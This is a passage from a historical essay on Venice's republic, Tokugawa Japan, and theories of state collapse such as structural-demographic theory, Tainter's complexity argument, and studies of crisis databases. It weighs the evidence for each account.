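A city republic could end through conquest or through the rise of a single ruler at home. The lagoon protected Venice mainly against conquest. In 1379 the Genoese captured Chioggia, at the lagoon's southern end, but the Venetians trapped them there and forced them to surrender. In 1509 a French army routed Venice's forces at Agnadello, and the republic lost most of its mainland territory within weeks, but its enemies still could not cross the lagoon to the city.

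Venice recovered most of that territory by 1517, largely because its enemies turned on each other. Pope Julius II, who had helped form the alliance against it, came to fear France more than Venice and changed sides. The constitution kept the government functioning in the meantime, but it could not have defeated the alliance.

The lagoon and the rivalry between larger powers explain much less about why no Venetian family seized power. Florence filled its chief offices by lot for terms of only two months, yet the Medici controlled it from 1434 by managing whose names went into the draw. In Venice, every adult nobleman had a seat in the Great Council by right, so no family could gain control by deciding who was eligible. This is a good reason to think that both the closure of the council and the rotation of offices contributed to stability.

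Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, offers some support for the view that Venice's constitution, and not only its lagoon, helped it last. Ragusa had a small hereditary nobility and, as Merelo-Guervós notes, rectors who served for one month and then could not serve again for two years. It had no lagoon, but it paid tribute for Ottoman protection and lasted as a republic until Napoleon's forces abolished it in 1808. Geography may still have helped Venice's constitution indirectly, because in the early centuries the city's leading families lived by trade in a crowded city and had few rural estates from which to raise private armies.

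### Decline and surrender

Portuguese ships reached India in 1498, but the older spice trade through Egypt and Syria revived in the mid-1500s. Venice's lasting losses came in the seventeenth century, when the Dutch and English took over much of the trade in Asia and competed in the Mediterranean. Venetian cloth output fell from nearly 29,000 pieces in 1602 to about 2,000 a year in the early eighteenth century.

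The Ottomans took Cyprus from Venice in 1571 and Crete in 1669, the latter after a 24-year war. Venice conquered the Peloponnese in the 1680s but lost it in 1715. After making peace in 1718, it mostly stayed neutral and let its forces run down.

The nobility shrank as well, from about 2,500 adult men in the mid-sixteenth century to fewer than 1,500 in the late eighteenth. Families often let only one son marry so as not to divide their property, and the plague of 1630–31 killed about a third of the city's people. To pay for the Cretan war, Venice began selling noble rank in 1646, usually for 100,000 ducats. It had admitted more than 120 families by 1718, but this did not stop the decline. Many of the remaining nobles were poor enough to sell their votes.

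It is easy to exaggerate the decay in hindsight. *‘Crisis’, ‘Decline’ and ‘Fall’ of the Serenissima* (Laven, 2022) notes that British observers after Napoleon blamed the republic's fall on moral and economic decline following the loss of Crete. Laven examines how far this hostile view came from Venetian historians of the period rather than from French writers with an interest in condemning the republic.

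Venice could have fallen even without internal decline. French armies also overthrew the old governments of the Dutch, the Genoese and the Swiss between 1795 and 1798, and Venice lost its usual protection in April 1797, when its two strongest neighbours made a deal in which France secretly promised Austria much of the Venetian mainland. But decline helps explain why the city hardly resisted, since it had few ships ready for war and its leaders doubted their subjects would fight for them.

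On 12 May the Great Council met to consider Napoleon's demand for a new government. Only 537 members came, though the rules required 600, and 512 of them voted to give up power. In October France handed the city to Austria.

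## Stability by restriction: Tokugawa Japan

The Tokugawa shoguns faced a different problem from Venice's nobles, who had to stop one man from rising above them. Each of Japan's regional lords, or *daimyo*, had his own castle, taxes and soldiers. The country had been in civil war for more than a century when Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated a rival coalition at Sekigahara in 1600. He left several of his strongest enemies in place because destroying them all would have meant more years of war. He and his successors then spent four decades designing rules to preserve the balance of power.

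Course notes from Willamette University put Japan's assessed output at 25.8 million *koku* (one *koku* is about 150 kg of rice). "Outer" lords, who had not been Ieyasu's vassals before 1600, held 9.4 million, or 36%. Related lords held 3.4 million and hereditary vassals 6.3 million, which leaves 6.7 million for the shogun and his direct retainers. The shogun filled most government posts with hereditary vassals, whose domains were small, so the lords with the most land generally held no office.

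Ieyasu also planned for the succession. He had gained power partly because the previous ruler, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, died in 1598 leaving a five-year-old heir. Ieyasu retired in favour of an adult son after two years as shogun. He also established three branch families that could supply an heir if the main line failed (Lauro 2012, *Displaying Authority*). One of them supplied an heir in 1716, and the Tokugawa never fought a war over the succession.

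### The restrictions and their purposes

| Restriction | Date | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed status groups | 1588–91, under Hideyoshi | Farmers and townsmen becoming soldiers |
| Ban on Christianity | 1614 | Loyalty to foreign priests and powers |
| One castle per domain, no repairs without permission | 1615 | Preparations for revolt |
| Official approval for lords' marriages | 1615 | Alliances between lords |
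| Ban on Japanese travel abroad | 1635 | Uncontrolled trade, missionaries, foreign quarrels |
| Alternate attendance | 1635 | Revolt by distant lords |

Several of these rules closed routes that earlier men had taken to power. Hideyoshi, born to a humble village family, rose through the army and then tried to separate warriors from farmers. Ieyasu built his coalition partly through marriages that Hideyoshi had forbidden, and later wrote the ban into law. The shogunate also kept emperors close to their palace in Kyoto and, according to Lauro, made lords ask permission to visit the city. A rebel with the emperor's support could have claimed legitimacy.

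Separating warriors from farmers also made revolt harder within each domain. The University of Tokyo's *Documents Concerning the Shimadzu Barony, 1603-1640* describes how samurai moved to their lords' castle towns and how lords increasingly paid them in rice instead of land. A samurai paid in rice had no farmers of his own to tax or lead.

### Alternate attendance

Chinese emperors rotated their officials, but the shoguns relied on alternate attendance (*sankin kōtai*). A lord normally spent every other year in Edo, while his wife and heir lived there permanently as hostages. Guards on the roads to Edo watched for women leaving and guns entering, since either could be a sign of revolt.

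The alternate attendance system grew out of voluntary displays of loyalty. The Shimazu family, who ruled Satsuma in the far southwest, fought against Ieyasu at Sekigahara but were later among the first to offer him hostages (Clements 2022, *Alternate Attendance Parades in the Japanese Domain of Satsuma*). By about 1618 many lords were already spending alternate years in Edo (*All Roads Lead to Edo*), and the third shogun made this compulsory in 1635.

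The cost was enormous. Samurai Archives, an online encyclopedia, gives the 1688 budget of Tosa, a domain about 500 miles from Edo:

| Tosa's budget, 1688 | *Kan* of silver | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Journey to or from Edo | 300 | 8% |
| Edo mansion | 1,422 | 36% |
| Repayment of merchants' loans | 1,042 | 26% |
| Everything else | 1,189 | 30% |

Alternate attendance therefore took 44% of the budget directly, and some of the loans had probably paid for earlier years in Edo. Domains typically spent between 40% and 70% of their budgets on attendance. Most of the money supported the lord's household in Edo, but the processions were also huge. More than 2,800 people accompanied Tosa's lord in 1697.

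Heavy spending left the lords less money for war, but the shogunate may not have intended to impoverish them. *All Roads Lead to Edo* points out that the shogunate repeatedly told lords to spend less, and in 1722 it temporarily cut their stay in Edo to six months. Much of the extravagance came from competition between the lords, who hired commoners to make their processions longer. Many writers have nevertheless concluded that the shogunate meant to ruin the lords, an idea that goes back at least to the Confucian scholar Ogyū Sorai, who died in 1728.

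Lords also benefited from the system. Clements shows that the Shimazu used the journey to display their own authority, stopping at a village of Korean potters who entertained them and offered gifts. From the mid-eighteenth century the shogunate could no longer enforce the dates of attendance, and lords came when it suited them. They still came, so habit and prestige must have partly replaced fear as reasons to attend.

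### Confiscation and its limits

After Sekigahara, Ieyasu confiscated about 90 domains worth more than 6 million koku. The shogunate took roughly 200 more over the following century and moved many other lords to new lands, away from the people who knew them. In 1619 Fukushima Masanori lost a domain of almost 500,000 koku for repairing Hiroshima Castle without proper permission.

Few confiscations were like his. Samurai Archives, citing the historian Mark Ravina, reports that only 3–12% were punishments for violating law, policy or procedure. Most involved the personal bond between lord and shogun, which ended if the lord misbehaved or died without a recognized heir. Each confiscation also put samurai out of work. After uncovering a plot among these masterless men in 1651, the shogunate made it easier for a dying lord to adopt an heir.

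The shogunate used its power to confiscate and transfer domains mainly against its own supporters. Hereditary vassals made up about half the lords but suffered 75% of confiscations and 90% of transfers after 1700. After 1650 the shogunate tried to reduce an outer lord's territory only twice, in 1664 and 1866, and the second attempt failed. Confiscation thus posed the least threat to the most dangerous lords. According to the University of Tokyo's account, the rule making every domain revocable could hardly be applied to lords as strong as the Shimazu.

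### Did Japan give up the gun?

In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth, argued that the Japanese stopped using guns after 1637 and went back to the sword. The book became popular with advocates of arms control. But Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) summarizes research by Japanese historians who reject Perrin's central claim.

Hideyoshi's "sword hunt" of 1588 ordered farmers to hand over all weapons, including guns. In practice, officials mostly restricted the wearing of swords, which marked a man's status, and farmers kept guns to drive boar and deer from their crops. Local records show how common these guns were:

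| Place | Year | Villagers' guns |
|---|---|---|
| Main parts of Kumamoto domain | 1634 | 1,630 |
| Main parts of Kumamoto domain | 1641 | 2,173 |
| Matsumoto domain | 1687 | More than 1,000 |
| Shiiba mountain villages | 1745 | 436, among 955 households |
| Shiiba mountain villages | 1836 | 586 |

Matsumoto's samurai had only 200 guns, fewer than the farmers there had. Samurai Archives reports an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 firearms in Japan at any one time. That estimate is rough and may be too low, because it is based on the number of samurai.

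The Shimabara-Amakusa uprising of 1637–38 shows how dangerous these guns could be and how little the authorities wanted to take them away. Farmers in western Kyushu, many of them Christians, rebelled against heavy taxes and religious persecution. The shogunate needed an army of about 120,000 to defeat them, and most of the estimated 37,000 rebels and family members died. One local lord confiscated 324 guns from the survivors. The shogunate removed him for failing to prevent the revolt, and in 1639 his successor gave the guns back.

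Enomoto argues that the important change was in how people used their weapons. In a 1610 order, the shogunate threatened to destroy any village that fought over land or water with guns, bows or spears. Villages decided who could be trusted with a gun and reported repairs to the domain. In later protests, farmers fired guns as signals but rarely at people, and lords seldom fired on them. Both sides had reason to keep this unwritten agreement, because a lord who shot his farmers risked losing his legitimacy and farmers who shot first risked return fire.

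Perrin was right at least that gun design changed little after the 1630s, and Lauro agrees that production and military technology declined. Peace, official restrictions and limited foreign contact all contributed. At the start of the 1850s, Japanese armies still had many matchlocks of a type the Portuguese had brought in 1543.

### How closed was the country?

Foreign contact worried the shoguns mainly because it could strengthen the lords. *Japan and the World, 1450-1770* explains that the Tokugawa wanted the profits, technology, intelligence and possible allies from trade to serve their own regime. Christianity made the danger more obvious. By 1585 the Portuguese controlled a fortified base at Nagasaki, and missionaries relied on converted lords to convert the lords' followers. After the Shimabara-Amakusa uprising, the shogunate expelled the Portuguese. It also required families to register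 with Buddhist temples to prove they were not Christian.

Trade and diplomacy continued under supervision. In the 1970s and 1980s, two historians changed the usual picture of this period. Toby (1977), in *Reopening the Question of Sakoku*, argued that the shogunate used diplomacy to strengthen its legitimacy, which it could not have done by cutting all ties. Arano, in *Foreign Relations in Early Modern Japan*, describes "four portals" through which contact continued:

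| Portal | In charge | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Nagasaki | Shogunate | Chinese and Dutch merchants |
| Tsushima | Sō family | Korea |
| Satsuma | Shimazu family | Kingdom of Ryukyu (Okinawa) |
| Matsumae | Matsumae family | Ainu of the north |

Korea sent 12 missions to the shogun between 1607 and 1811, and Ryukyu sent 18 between 1634 and 1850. After China lifted its own restrictions in 1684, more than 100 Chinese ships a year came to Nagasaki until the shogunate imposed quotas. Arano also finds that China and Korea regulated private travel and trade in ways comparable to Japan's.

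These corrections can go too far. "Closed" is wrong for Japan's relations with its neighbours, but it is fairly accurate for its direct relations with most of Europe. Japanese subjects could not legally travel to Europe or Southeast Asia, and the Dutch were the only Europeans allowed to trade with Japan. Foreign trade also shrank as the mines produced less silver and copper for export and Japanese farmers began supplying silk and sugar. By 1770 the trade with Korea had almost ceased.

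The term *sakoku*, or "closed country", dates only from about 1801, when Russian and British ships had begun to appear. According to *Japan and the World, 1450-1770*, officials then started to describe the shogun's control of foreign relations as the sacred and unchangeable policy of the dynasty's founders, hoping to stop lords from making their own foreign contacts. This description also made it harder for the shogunate to compromise later, because any concession would look like a betrayal of its ancestors.

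### Rice revenue, debt and protest

The shogunate had kept relations between the lords stable, but it was less able to keep the economy from changing. The shogunate and the lords collected most of their tax as a share of the rice harvest, while a growing part of the country's wealth came from cotton, silk, sake and trade, which they taxed lightly. Samurai received their stipends in rice and sold it for cash, so they lost income whenever rice became cheaper than other goods. Alternate attendance further strained the lords' finances by forcing them to spend large amounts of cash in Edo.

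Lords borrowed from merchants and cut their samurai's stipends. In 1789 the shogunate cancelled or eased about 1.2 million gold *ryō* of its retainers' debts, which helped the retainers briefly but made lenders more cautious. The shogunate raised money by putting less precious metal in its coins, and prices rose.

Famines exposed how little governments had in reserve. During the worst years of the 1780s, when summers were cold and Mount Asama erupted, the number of commoners in the population registers fell by more than 900,000, though some of them had left their villages rather than died. Famine returned in the 1830s. In 1837 Ōshio Heihachirō, a former police official, led an uprising in Osaka that lasted a day but burned about a fifth of the city.

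The historian Aoki Kōji catalogued about 3,200 peasant uprisings between 1590 and 1867, or about 12 a year. There were more than 100 in 1866 alone. Better records may explain part of the apparent increase, and most of these protests were attempts to negotiate taxes or prices, not to overthrow anyone. Howell (2006) argues that the catalogued uprisings miss much everyday conflict, which was endemic by the mid-nineteenth century. Peasants did not bring down the shogunate, but their protests drained its money and attention while more organized opponents prepared.

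Those opponents came from the outer domains, several of which were among Japan's richest. In the 1830s Satsuma told its creditors that it would repay some 5 million ryō over 250 years, without interest. It also ran a harsh sugar monopoly on its southern islands and profited from trade through Ryukyu. Chōshū, at the western end of the main island, brought its debts under control too. Both domains had fought against Ieyasu in 1600 and had unusually many samurai.

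The shogunate tried its own reforms from 1841 to 1843. Its chief minister, Mizuno Tadakuni, ordered lords to exchange their lands around Edo and Osaka for lands elsewhere. They resisted, and he fell from office. The shogunate had routinely moved lords in the seventeenth century, so their successful resistance made its loss of authority clear ten years before an American fleet arrived. But only a few domains reformed successfully, and most were as indebted as the shogunate.

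### From Perry to the fall

Commodore Matthew Perry reached Edo Bay with four American warships in July 1853 and demanded a treaty. Some officials wanted to make concessions until Japan could defend itself. Others warned that concessions would reveal the shogunate's weakness and encourage lords to rebel. The chief councillor, Abe Masahiro, hoped to share responsibility for the decision and asked all the lords for their opinions. They gave him no clear answer, but came to expect a say in national policy because he had asked.

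The shogunate signed a first treaty in 1854 and opened several ports to trade under further treaties in 1858. The emperor had refused to approve the 1858 treaty with the United States, so the shogun's opponents could claim to be defending the emperor. In 1860 samurai assassinated Ii Naosuke, the minister responsible for the treaty. Foreign trade drove up prices, and opponents blamed the shogunate for that too.

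In 1862 the shogunate reduced alternate attendance to 100 days every three years and let the lords' families go home, partly so domains could spend more on defence. TheCollector dates the end of the system to that year. The families had served as hostages, and the shogunate released them just as the lords were gaining access to modern weapons.

Foreign bombardments of Satsuma in 1863 and Chōshū in 1864 convinced leaders in both domains that they could not expel Westerners with old weapons. A trial reproduced in lecture slides by the historian Toru Hoya shows why the new rifles mattered. Twenty men fired 200 shots at a large target at each distance:

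| Distance in yards | Smoothbore musket hits | Minié rifle hits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74.5% | 94.5% |
| 200 | 42.5% | 80% |
| 300 | 16% | 55% |
| 400 | 4.5% | 52.5% |

In 1866 the shogunate went to war with Chōshū, which was resisting an order to give up part of its land as punishment for attacking Kyoto. Satsuma had secretly allied with Chōshū and refused to send troops to fight for the shogunate. A samurai from another domain wrote with astonishment that Chōshū's riflemen scattered, took cover and showed only their faces when they fired. The shogunate lost, and every lord could see that it could not punish a disobedient domain.

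The shogunate was modernizing too, so rifles alone didn't decide the outcome. Between 1862 and 1867 it turned its army into rifle units and recruited many commoners. In January 1868, its forces outnumbered those of Satsuma and Chōshū by about three to one at Toba-Fushimi, near Kyoto, but they were poorly led and attacked in narrow columns. Satsuma and Chōshū then displayed the emperor's banner, and some of the shogunate's allies changed sides. The last shogun, Yoshinobu, had formally returned power to the emperor two months earlier, hoping to keep a leading role. After the defeat he fled to Edo, and his officials surrendered the castle there that spring without a battle. Some of his supporters fought on in the north until 1869.

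### Did isolation preserve the order or store up its failure?

Events after 1859 support the shoguns' original reasons for controlling trade. Hoya's records show that Satsuma bought roughly 6,600 guns through foreign merchants at Nagasaki in 1867 and 1868. The restrictions were meant to prevent such purchases and had done so for more than two centuries.

But the same policy left the shogunate with few modern ships and guns when Perry came. It is unclear how much of that weakness came from isolation. China traded with Europeans on a much larger scale and still lost the First Opium War. The most important military advances, including steam warships and mass-produced rifles, came after 1800, so even if Japan had opened in 1750, it would still have had to industrialize to keep up. Greater contact might have given Japan more time to prepare, but it might also have let the outer lords get modern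 weapons sooner.

The political arrangement of 1600 seems to have been the more basic weakness. It preserved hostile domains with their own armies, and the shogunate never gained the power to tax them regularly. This was manageable while no foreign power threatened Japan. When one did, the shogunate needed national revenue and a national army, and it could not create either without taking power from the lords who were supposed to support it.

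The restrictions also did not make the regime last unusually long. Ciliberti found that empires lasted 298 years on average. If their risk of ending were constant, about 41% would last at least as long as the shogunate's 265 years. The shogunate's internal peace was more unusual, since Japan had no major war between 1638 and the 1860s.

### Recovery under a new regime

Under the new government, named Meiji after the emperor's reign, Japan recovered much faster than Egypt or China did after most of their breakdowns. In 1871 the government abolished the domains, compensating the lords with pensions and taking over their debts. In 1873 it introduced conscription and a land tax paid in money. It ended samurai stipends in 1876, and the next year its conscript army defeated a large rebellion of former samurai in Satsuma. By 1895 Japan had beaten China in a war.

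The leaders of the Meiji Restoration of 1868 dismantled the shogunate, the domains and the status system within a decade. They could do this without a long struggle over who had the right to rule because the emperor had survived as a source of legitimacy separate from the shogun.

The Meiji leaders also inherited a literate population, village registers, good roads and a national market, which the lords' constant travel and spending had helped to create. Many of the new ministers were samurai who had learned to govern in Satsuma or Chōshū, domains with their own budgets and armies.

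## Decay from within: rival elites, empty treasuries and costly complexity

The Tokugawa shogunate was short of money and losing its hold over the lords well before American ships arrived. Several theories treat such weakness as the normal result of long stability, so they expect political orders to decay even without a drought or an invasion. Hartley (2023), in *State crisis theory*, finds that research on the subject has long been split between five traditions. The main theories disagree about what builds up before a breakdown, with candidates including surplus elites, administrative costs, interest groups and inequality.

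### Structural-demographic theory

The sociologist Jack Goldstone developed structural-demographic theory in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991), and Peter Turchin and Sergey Nefedov applied it to cycles of two or three centuries in *Secular Cycles* (2009). The theory divides a society into ordinary people, elites and the state. After an early period of peace and growth, the population outgrows the farmland, and wages and harvests per person fall. Cheap labour and high rents enrich landowners, so more families can afford to seek high office. The number of posts hardly grows, so more people seek elite positions than can hold them, a condition called elite overproduction. A larger population also costs more to govern and defend, while the rich resist taxation, so the treasury runs down.

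A famine, a lost war or an assassination may then set off a breakdown, but in this theory the pressures that had already built up matter more. Elites also play a leading role. In Goldstone's view, poor people rarely bring down a state unless part of the elite attacks it too.

Goldstone combined the three pressures in a political stress index:

PSI = MMP × EMP × SFD

Mass mobilization potential (MMP) stands for hardship among ordinary people, elite mobilization potential (EMP) for competition over elite positions, and state fiscal distress (SFD) for the government's shortage of money. Researchers choose measures of each term to suit the society. In *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China*, Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) used people per unit of farmland for MMP, people per top examination degree for EMP, and the budget deficit divided by revenue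 for SFD.

Suppose that over a century farmland per person falls by half, top degrees per person fall by a third, and the deficit rises from 5% to 20% of revenue. MMP doubles, EMP rises by half and SFD quadruples, so the index becomes 2 × 1.5 × 4 = 12 times as high. An average of the three would be only 2.5 times as high. The index is their product because, according to the theory, the pressures reinforce one another. For example, hungry farmers are more dangerous when ambitious men are ready to lead them and the state can't pay its soldiers.

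Multiplying the terms also causes a problem in years with a budget surplus, because the fiscal term is then negative and more hardship would lower the index. Researchers can avoid this by rescaling the term, but the result then depends partly on the scale they choose.

### The fall of the Qing

China's population grew from about 125 million in 1700 to more than 400 million in 1850, while its farmland and its government posts grew very little. Orlandi and colleagues collected these signs of pressure:

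| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland per person, hectares | 0.31 (1766) | 0.18 (1812) |
| Candidates in the metropolitan examination | 2,500 (1691) | 6,000 (1850) |
| Share of those candidates who passed | 6.2% (1691) | 3.5% (1850) |
| Officials who had bought their degrees | 22% (1764) | 51% (1871) |

Labourers' average height fell from 164 cm in 1810–50 to below 162 cm by the end of the century, which suggests that they were eating less or falling ill more often. The government sold more than 315,000 degrees between 1820 and 1850 to raise money, and this increased the number of men who expected posts. Most senior leaders of the Taiping Rebellion had failed the examinations repeatedly, including Hong Xiuquan, who failed four times, and his cousin Hong Rengan, who failed five.

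To test the theory, Orlandi and colleagues compared the index with internal war in each of 28 decades between 1640 and 1910. They measured internal war by adding up the years each rebellion lasted. The index accounted for about half of the variation between decades. It predicted internal war best when they used its value from ten years earlier, which suggests that the pressure rose before the rebellions did. Drought, famine and foreign war had no significant relationship with internal war once the index was in the model. None of the index's three components predicted internal war as well alone as the full index did.

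This is a good result for one dynasty, but it is weaker evidence of cause than it looks. Both the index and the number of wars rose over two centuries, and two rising series often correlate even when neither affects the other. The fiscal term also partly measures war, since suppressing the Taiping cost more than 290 million taels of silver. The researchers partly dealt with this by including the previous decade's wars in the model, but they filled gaps in the data with a smoothing method that can draw on later years. The index for the 1840s may therefore reflect some of the wartime deficits of the 1850s.

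The measure of elite competition is also imperfect because it relies on the assumption that the number of candidates grew with the population. The number of candidates at the metropolitan examination was almost the same in 1742 (5,993) and 1850 (6,000). Competition seems to have grown mainly at the provincial level, where the number of candidates tripled in Shandong and Sichuan.

The index fits the Taiping Rebellion better than the end of the dynasty. It peaked in the 1840s, six decades before the 1911 revolution. By then the population had fallen in places, and the pass rate had recovered to 5.5% by 1890. Orlandi and colleagues reply that this relief came too late and that the index never returned to its early levels. That may be true, but a theory that allows a 60-year delay can fit many different dates.

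### Complexity and Rome's silver coins

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), Tainter argues that societies deal with threats and shortages by adding officials, soldiers, roads and rules. They try cheap and effective solutions first, so each later addition costs more and achieves less. He calls this a diminishing marginal return on complexity.

Suppose spending C units on government produces benefits of 20√C. The net gain, 20√C − C, is greatest at 100 units of spending, which bring 200 units of benefits. If new problems push spending to 400 units, the benefits double to 400, but the net gain falls to zero. At that point, people lose nothing by letting the government disappear. This is why Tainter describes collapse as an economical choice for many of those who go through it.

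Rome is Tainter's best-known example. The Republic paid for its wars with treasure from the rich kingdoms it conquered. Once expansion slowed, emperors had to pay permanent garrisons out of each year's harvest taxes, with little in reserve for emergencies. They met many emergencies by putting less silver in the coinage. The denarius, Rome's standard silver coin, was almost pure under Augustus and about half silver under Septimius Severus. By around 270, the main silver coin contained less than 5% silver. Debasement let an emperor pay more soldiers with the same amount of silver, but prices later rose and people paid their taxes in the debased coins. The emperors after 284 restored order with a larger army and bureaucracy, but Tainter argues that the taxes needed to fund them left many farmers with little reason to support the empire.

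The coins are good evidence that emperors were short of money, but much weaker evidence that complexity was the reason. Severus needed silver partly because he had won the throne in a civil war and raised his soldiers' pay, so Rome's lack of a settled succession explains some of the debasement. The eastern half of the empire is also a difficulty for Tainter, because its administration was equally elaborate, yet the gold coin Constantine introduced kept its purity at Constantinople for about seven centuries.

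### Can a curve identify a cause?

Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, try to give Tainter's theory a mathematical form. They fitted one equation to the territory of fourteen empires, from the Islamic Caliphate to the British Empire and Nazi Germany. If τ is the number of years since an empire's peak (negative before it), its territory grows each year at the rate

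r(1 − e^(ατ))

where r is the rate of expansion at the start and α is the rate at which an opposing burden grows. They call this burden the "chronophage", or time-eater, and interpret it as the rising cost of administration and coordination. For Britain they estimate r at 1.3% a year, α at 7% and the peak at 1923. The equation then has British territory shrinking by 1.3% a year in 1933 and by almost 10% a year in 1953.

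The curves follow the data fairly closely, but a close fit was likely, because the equation has four adjustable numbers for each empire and all fourteen empires rose and then shrank. The researchers also smoothed out some sudden losses they considered implausible, including Portugal's loss of 90% of its territory between 1820 and 1822, although Brazil did become independent in 1822. They left out Rome because its expansion did not meet their assumption that early growth takes few resources, so the results don't cover Tainter's main example. They also left out the Byzantines, the Ming and the Ottomans.

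The burden in the equation also doesn't depend on complexity. It grows at a fixed rate whether the empire expands, stands still or gives up half its provinces, so it could equally represent stronger rivals or nationalist movements. Nazi Germany, which Allied armies destroyed, fits the curve about as well as the Mughal Empire does, so a good fit can't show whether a decline came from inside or outside.

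The estimates are also hard to interpret. The ratio of r to α ranges from 0.017 for imperial Japan to 692 for the Caliphate. At ratios as high as the Caliphate's, the curve is almost a symmetrical bell, and very different values of α produce nearly the same shape.

Roman and colleagues offer independent evidence of the burden for three empires. For example, Britain's overseas Colonial Service grew from about 1,000 officers in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954. They estimate this growth at 5–7% a year, close to their α of 7%. But more than half of it came after 1938, when the empire was already past its peak. The researchers also accept that other flexible curves can reproduce the same pattern. To identify a cause, someone would have to measure administrative costs in many states and show that they rose before the decline began.

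### Interest groups and oligarchs

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson argued that stable societies are burdened by organized groups such as guilds, cartels and professional associations. These groups take a long time to form, so a society has more of them the longer it stays stable. Each can gain by winning privileges for its members at everyone else's expense. If a group receives 1% of national income, it bears only 1% of any general loss, so a privilege worth 1 million to its members pays off unless it costs the whole country more than 100 million. As these privileges accumulate, the economy adapts more slowly.

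Olson's main evidence was that West Germany and Japan, where war and occupation had broken up many old organizations, grew faster after 1945 than Britain did. But countries recovering from destruction often grow quickly anyway. His theory is also about economic growth, and slow growth doesn't necessarily bring down a government. Venice's galley operators colluded over prices, much as he would expect, yet the republic lasted almost three more centuries.

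Kemp makes inequality the central cause of collapse in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He argues that rulers and the rich gradually take a larger share of wealth and power, which makes ordinary people poorer and increases corruption and infighting at the top. Small ruling groups also make bad decisions, such as expanding too far or exhausting the land. A weakened society may collapse in a war, epidemic or drought that it could once have survived. The account overlaps with structural-demographic theory, but Kemp starts from the concentration of power and Goldstone from population growth.

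*Inequality, unrest and the failure of states* (Lawson and Oak, 2018) models how inequality could lead to a sudden collapse. In each round, factions choose whether to cooperate by pooling their resources and dividing them according to power. More powerful factions receive more resources, which make them more powerful still, so inequality grows. A faction that rebels suffers a loss but gains standing.

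If several factions each contribute 10 units to a pool of 100, and a rebel can keep 8 units by itself, a faction with 7.5% of the power will leave because it receives only 7.5 units. The pool then falls to 90. A second faction, which had 8.2% of the power and was content with 8.2 units, now receives just under 8 and leaves too, so one departure can set off many. In this model, a state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful, because the weaker factions then receive the least.

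Lawson and Oak checked that this pattern holds when the model's assumptions change, but they did not test it on data. Their historical examples are powerful rulers whose reigns ended in or led to unrest, such as Akhenaten and Commodus. A fair test would also include powerful rulers who left a stable state behind, such as Augustus. Venice is a problem for both Kemp and the model, since a hereditary oligarchy governed it for five centuries and faced no serious revolt in the city for most of that time.

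### When well-run states fell

The evidence gives only weak support to the idea that greedy rulers destroy states. In *Moral Collapse and State Failure*, Blanton, Feinman and colleagues (2020) scored 30 premodern states on public services, administration and limits on rulers' power. The more autocratic states had more tax revolts, factional violence and succession crises. But they lasted about 152 years on average, compared with 166 for the better-run ones, and a difference that small could be chance. The figures support little more than Feinman's comment to the Field Museum (2020) that well-governed states "may have been able to sustain themselves slightly longer".

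The well-run states also more often suffered a "major" decline, in which farming, population and the economy shrank across the whole country. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04) and is based on only 19 states.

Blanton and colleagues attribute the result to how these states raised money. Their rulers depended on taxes from ordinary subjects, who paid because they expected granaries, roads and honest courts in return. When rulers broke this bargain, people stopped cooperating, revenue fell and services failed. An autocrat who lived off his own estates or mines had less to lose from public distrust. Roads and markets had also made people in well-run states more dependent on one another, so the state's collapse disrupted more of their lives.

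Ming China is one of their four main examples. Its founder, the Hongwu emperor, set up schools and village granaries and punished corrupt officials. He also carried out purges, which a high score for government does not rule out. The Wanli emperor, who reigned from 1572 to 1620, avoided his officials and used palace eunuchs to extract money illegally. Venice is another. In the 1620s the sons of Doge Giovanni Corner broke the rules that bound a doge's family, and the Council of Ten did little about it.

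In both cases the delay before collapse weakens the argument. By the researchers' own account, Ming emperors began to neglect their duties soon after 1400, but the dynasty lasted until 1644. Venice survived the Corner affair by more than 170 years. One can find a bad ruler some time before the end of any long history, so testing the theory requires counting the bad rulers whose states recovered. The link between the quality of government and the severity of collapse is more useful, because it doesn't depend on judging rulers' characters after the fact.

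### Where the theories disagree

The long-lived orders examined here don't all support the same theory. Qing China contradicts Tainter's theory of costly complexity. In one series that Orlandi and colleagues use, the number of officials fell slightly between 1764 and 1895, from 2,071 to 1,975, while the population doubled. The country had too little administration for its size, and its government cost little by the standards of the time.

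Tokugawa Japan fits structural-demographic theory poorly, because its population hardly grew between the 1720s and the 1840s, yet the shogunate, which relied on taxing rice, ran short of money. Venice fits even less well, because its nobility shrank in the republic's last two centuries.

Shortage of revenue is the only element nearly all these cases share. The cause differed each time, from tax-exempt estates in Old Kingdom Egypt to lost provinces in the western Roman Empire and rebellion in Qing China. A government that can't pay its soldiers and officials is already close to failing, so an empty treasury may be more a symptom than a cause.

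### What happened in 168 crises

Most of these theories grew out of a few famous collapses. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) analyses a wider set of 168 crises from the Crisis Database, ranging from prehistory to the industrial age. For each crisis, it records consequences such as civil war, epidemics and population loss, along with any reforms.

Hoyer, Holder and colleagues found that the consequences of crises were uncorrelated, so a crisis with one of them was no more likely than other crises to have another. The set of consequences that a crisis had was also "largely unpredictable". In a preprint of the study (2024), they list traits of a society that did not predict this set, including its territorial size, its religion, the size of its administration and how recently it existed. They conclude that there was no typical crisis.

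If the consequences are independent, the worst crises may need no special explanation. The team's severity score counts 15 possible consequences. If each had a 25% chance of occurring in any crisis, regardless of the others, about 13 of 168 crises would have at most one consequence and about three would have eight or more. Historians might look for deep reasons why those three societies suffered so much more than the 13, even though chance alone had produced the difference.

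The database can't show whether pressure leads to crisis, because it contains only periods that historians already regarded as crises. It leaves out societies that had poor farmers, frustrated elites and an empty treasury but stayed calm.

### Crises that societies averted

*Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) examines four of the few societies in the database that came through with little damage: early republican Rome, England in the age of the Chartists (a mass movement for the vote), Russia under Alexander II and the United States in the Progressive Era.

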